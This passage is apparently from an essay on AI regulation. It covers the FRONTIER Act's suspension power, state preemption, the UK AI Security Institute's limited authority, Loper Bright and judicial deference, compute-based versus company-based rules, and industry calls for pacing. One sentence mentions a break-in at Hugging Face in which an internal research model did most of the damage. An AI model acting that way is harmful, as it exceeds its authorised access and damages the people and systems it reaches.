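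The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would authorise something much closer to the halt order. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model, but only after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The regulator in the hypothetical case could not honestly make that finding, because its staff cannot tell which experts are right. A law that allowed a short halt for testing would need a strict time limit and a lower standard, such as a credible and unresolved disagreement among people who have examined the model.

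The bill may change a good deal before it passes, if it passes at all. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on openness, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a revision outlined on 19 November would let stronger state laws stand. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which the head of a technology trade group asked for one national standard. The Utah bill's sponsor objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Companies can follow one rule more easily than fifty, but states that try different rules can learn which work.

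Voters have given Congress some reason to act. Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll after the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, it is unclear how many of those voters were thinking about power bills and how many about dangerous models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the new Democratic majorities as having an apparent mandate on AI policy but no settled plan.

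### Britain's testers

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Parliament has not given it the power to demand a model, order a change or stop a release. The institute's findings create no duties, so a company that disagrees with them has nothing to appeal against.

The institute therefore has theoretical authority at most, and it depends on companies' goodwill for much of its evidence. It might do better if it could demand access to models but not control their release, because it could then examine models that a company would prefer not to share.

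*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) assesses six arrangements, including the British institute, the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary commitments, against standards from political theory. Rost counts an arrangement as accountable only if someone can see what the company does, make it explain itself and impose consequences. The British institute can do some of the first two with the company's cooperation, but it cannot impose consequences. Across the six cases, the requirement to justify decisions in terms people could accept came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct the systems. Rost made all the ratings himself. He also warns that the most capable AI systems have some of the weakest institutions, so his sample cannot show whether the strain comes from the systems' capability or the institutions' weakness.

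### What American judges still leave to experts

If Congress creates an AI regulator, companies will challenge its orders in court. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishermen challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently and explained it well.

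At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example of what might go wrong. She argued that legislators cannot foresee what the technology will do, so they will leave gaps in the law, and she thought they would rather have experts fill them than judges. The majority answered that interpreting statutes is the judges' own field, and that agencies' technical knowledge gives them no special skill at it.

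The ruling leaves most deference on technical findings in place. Judges review an agency's facts and predictions under a separate test of whether the agency considered the evidence and gave a reasonable explanation. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that buried nuclear waste would not leak. It said judges must be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". It also noted that the commission had disclosed how uncertain the assumption was.

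Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law and the Commerce Secretary suspended a model. If she read "imminent" to include a danger two years away, a judge would decide whether the word could mean that and would not have to defer to her. If she found that the model could break into a power company's network, the judge would probably accept the finding as long as she had explained the tests and answered the developer's objections.

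Many disputes would fall in between, because whether a risk is "catastrophic" depends on both the meaning of the word and the facts. Congress can reduce the problem by expressly leaving a definition to the Secretary. Judges would then mostly check that she stayed within the limits Congress set.

Even when courts defer to an agency on facts, the agency must give reasons. The day before *Loper Bright*, in *Ohio v. EPA*, the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to answer an important objection. An unexplained order to an AI company would probably fail that test, but the test might not apply. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from much of this review, so a government that used export law to restrict a model might never have to meet that test. *Loper Bright* also concerns federal courts reading federal statutes, so it doesn't settle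 how California's or New York's courts should treat their own regulators.

### How much each order depends on disputed facts

The laws and bills differ widely in how much officials would need to know before using them. The earlier threshold for waiting, the cost of the delay divided by the loss from the disaster, applies only if the tests would prevent the disaster. If an order costs *C* and prevents only a share *s* of disasters that would each cost *L*, it is worthwhile when the chance of disaster, *p*, exceeds *C*/(*sL*). The table applies this formula to a $100 billion disaster. The costs and shares are invented.

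| Order | Cost | Share of disasters it prevents | Worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and report incidents | $500,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Open the model to official testers without delaying it | $5 million | 20% | 1 in 4,000 |
| Halt the launch until outsiders have tested the model | $200 million | 100% | 1 in 500 |
| Stop development for a year | $5 billion | 100% | 1 in 20 |

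An expert who puts the chance at one in 1,000 should support the first two orders and oppose the halt. One who puts it at one in 50 should support the halt but not the year-long stop, and one who puts it at one in 100,000 should reject all four orders. A lighter order therefore doesn't win everyone's agreement, but two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 200 can both have reason to support it.

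The result depends on whether the lighter orders accomplish anything. If officials never read the incident reports, and the reports prevent only 0.5% of disasters, the threshold for reporting rises to one in 1,000. A reporting law without staff to act on it may be hard to justify despite its low cost.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Supporters of a long pause would object that $100 billion is far too low an estimate of the loss. People who fear extinction would put it thousands of times higher, which would lower the threshold in proportion. The case for the pause would then rest on the estimates that experts dispute most.

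Each order also requires a different kind of knowledge. To enforce a reporting rule, officials need to know which companies it covers and whether a report arrived. Official testers need technical skill, but they can begin without a view on whether the model is dangerous. To order a halt, officials need evidence about a particular model, and to keep it off the market after testing, they need a defensible conclusion about what the tests showed.

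### Rules for models and rules for companies

Lawmakers who want a simple trigger for regulation have usually chosen the amount of computation used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training computation is a poor sign of danger and is becoming a less reliable one. Soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending more time on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

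Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation that produced artificial training data, or a training run that failed and started again. They also ask whether the law should cover a cheaper model built on a better design that a company discovered using a covered model. Two states could answer these questions differently, and a company could arrange its work to stay just below the threshold.

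Better methods also move dangerous models below a fixed computation threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needs 4 × 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 in two years and half that in three. The law would stop covering equally capable new models, even though they would be no safer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Accountants can measure spending without settling any dispute about how AI works. Officials could also examine a company as a whole, including its security and its use of unreleased models. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good argument for this approach, because an internal research model did most of the damage and a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

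Rules for companies can also miss dangerous models, because a small firm might build one cheaply or modify one that somebody else has published. A spending threshold high enough to exempt start-ups would exempt that firm too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models should keep some role. The Utah bill combined the two approaches by covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserving its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year.

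A company-based rule is easier to justify while experts disagree, as long as it mainly requires openness and good procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce the uncertainty. But a company's size doesn't show whether its next model is safe, so an official who wants to stop that model still needs evidence about it.

### When the companies ask for limits

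In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to pace its development of new models. Hindustan Times reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him and that Trump dismissed their concerns. El Cronista reports that some industry leaders also asked for federal regulation, which Trump ruled out.

In making these appeals, the companies did not consent to whatever limits a government might choose. After its June statement, Anthropic would find it hard to deny that government may have a power to block unsafe releases, but it could still object to an order that came without reasons. The statement also cannot bind a rival that never asked for regulation, or the small developers who had no part in the discussion.

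The accord is closer to consent because the companies signed it. A promise can create a moral duty even if no court will enforce it, so a company that quietly dropped its auditor would be doing something wrong. However, the companies promised a set of controls and did not promise to obey Jay Clayton.

The appeals are better evidence of a coordination problem, in which each developer would accept a delay if its rivals also waited. That would explain why rivals publicly support a common pace while continuing to race. But a company could make the same appeal for show if it expected the president to refuse, since it wouldn't expect to have to slow down.

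An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the appeals might indicate sincerity. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company really wants common limits. It would call for them 80% of the time if it did, and 50% of the time if it only wanted to look responsible. After the call, the chance that it is sincere rises to about 62%. If the company then backs a specific bill that would delay its own models, which a sincere company would do 60% of the time and an insincere one 10%, the chance rises to about 91%. Regulators should therefore pay more attention to how companies lobby on actual bills than to what their executives say about pacing.

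Self-interest could explain some of the support. A limit on the pace of development might protect the companies already in front, and a federal law might free them from stricter state laws. A limit that ended a race no developer wants would still be just as useful if it also raised their profits. But companies may support only the limits that burden them least or burden their smaller rivals most. Lawmakers can check for this by asking which companies would have to change their practices. The main duties in SB 53, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they do little to keep start-ups out.

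Employees who call for limits cannot consent on their employer's behalf, but they may be better witnesses. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning the public about risks. Signatories who own shares in their company are speaking against their own financial interest. But signatories are also self-selected, because colleagues who think the danger is small have little reason to write such a letter. So what they have seen is more useful to a regulator than how many of them sign, which is a good reason for laws like SB 53 to protect employees who report what they have seen.
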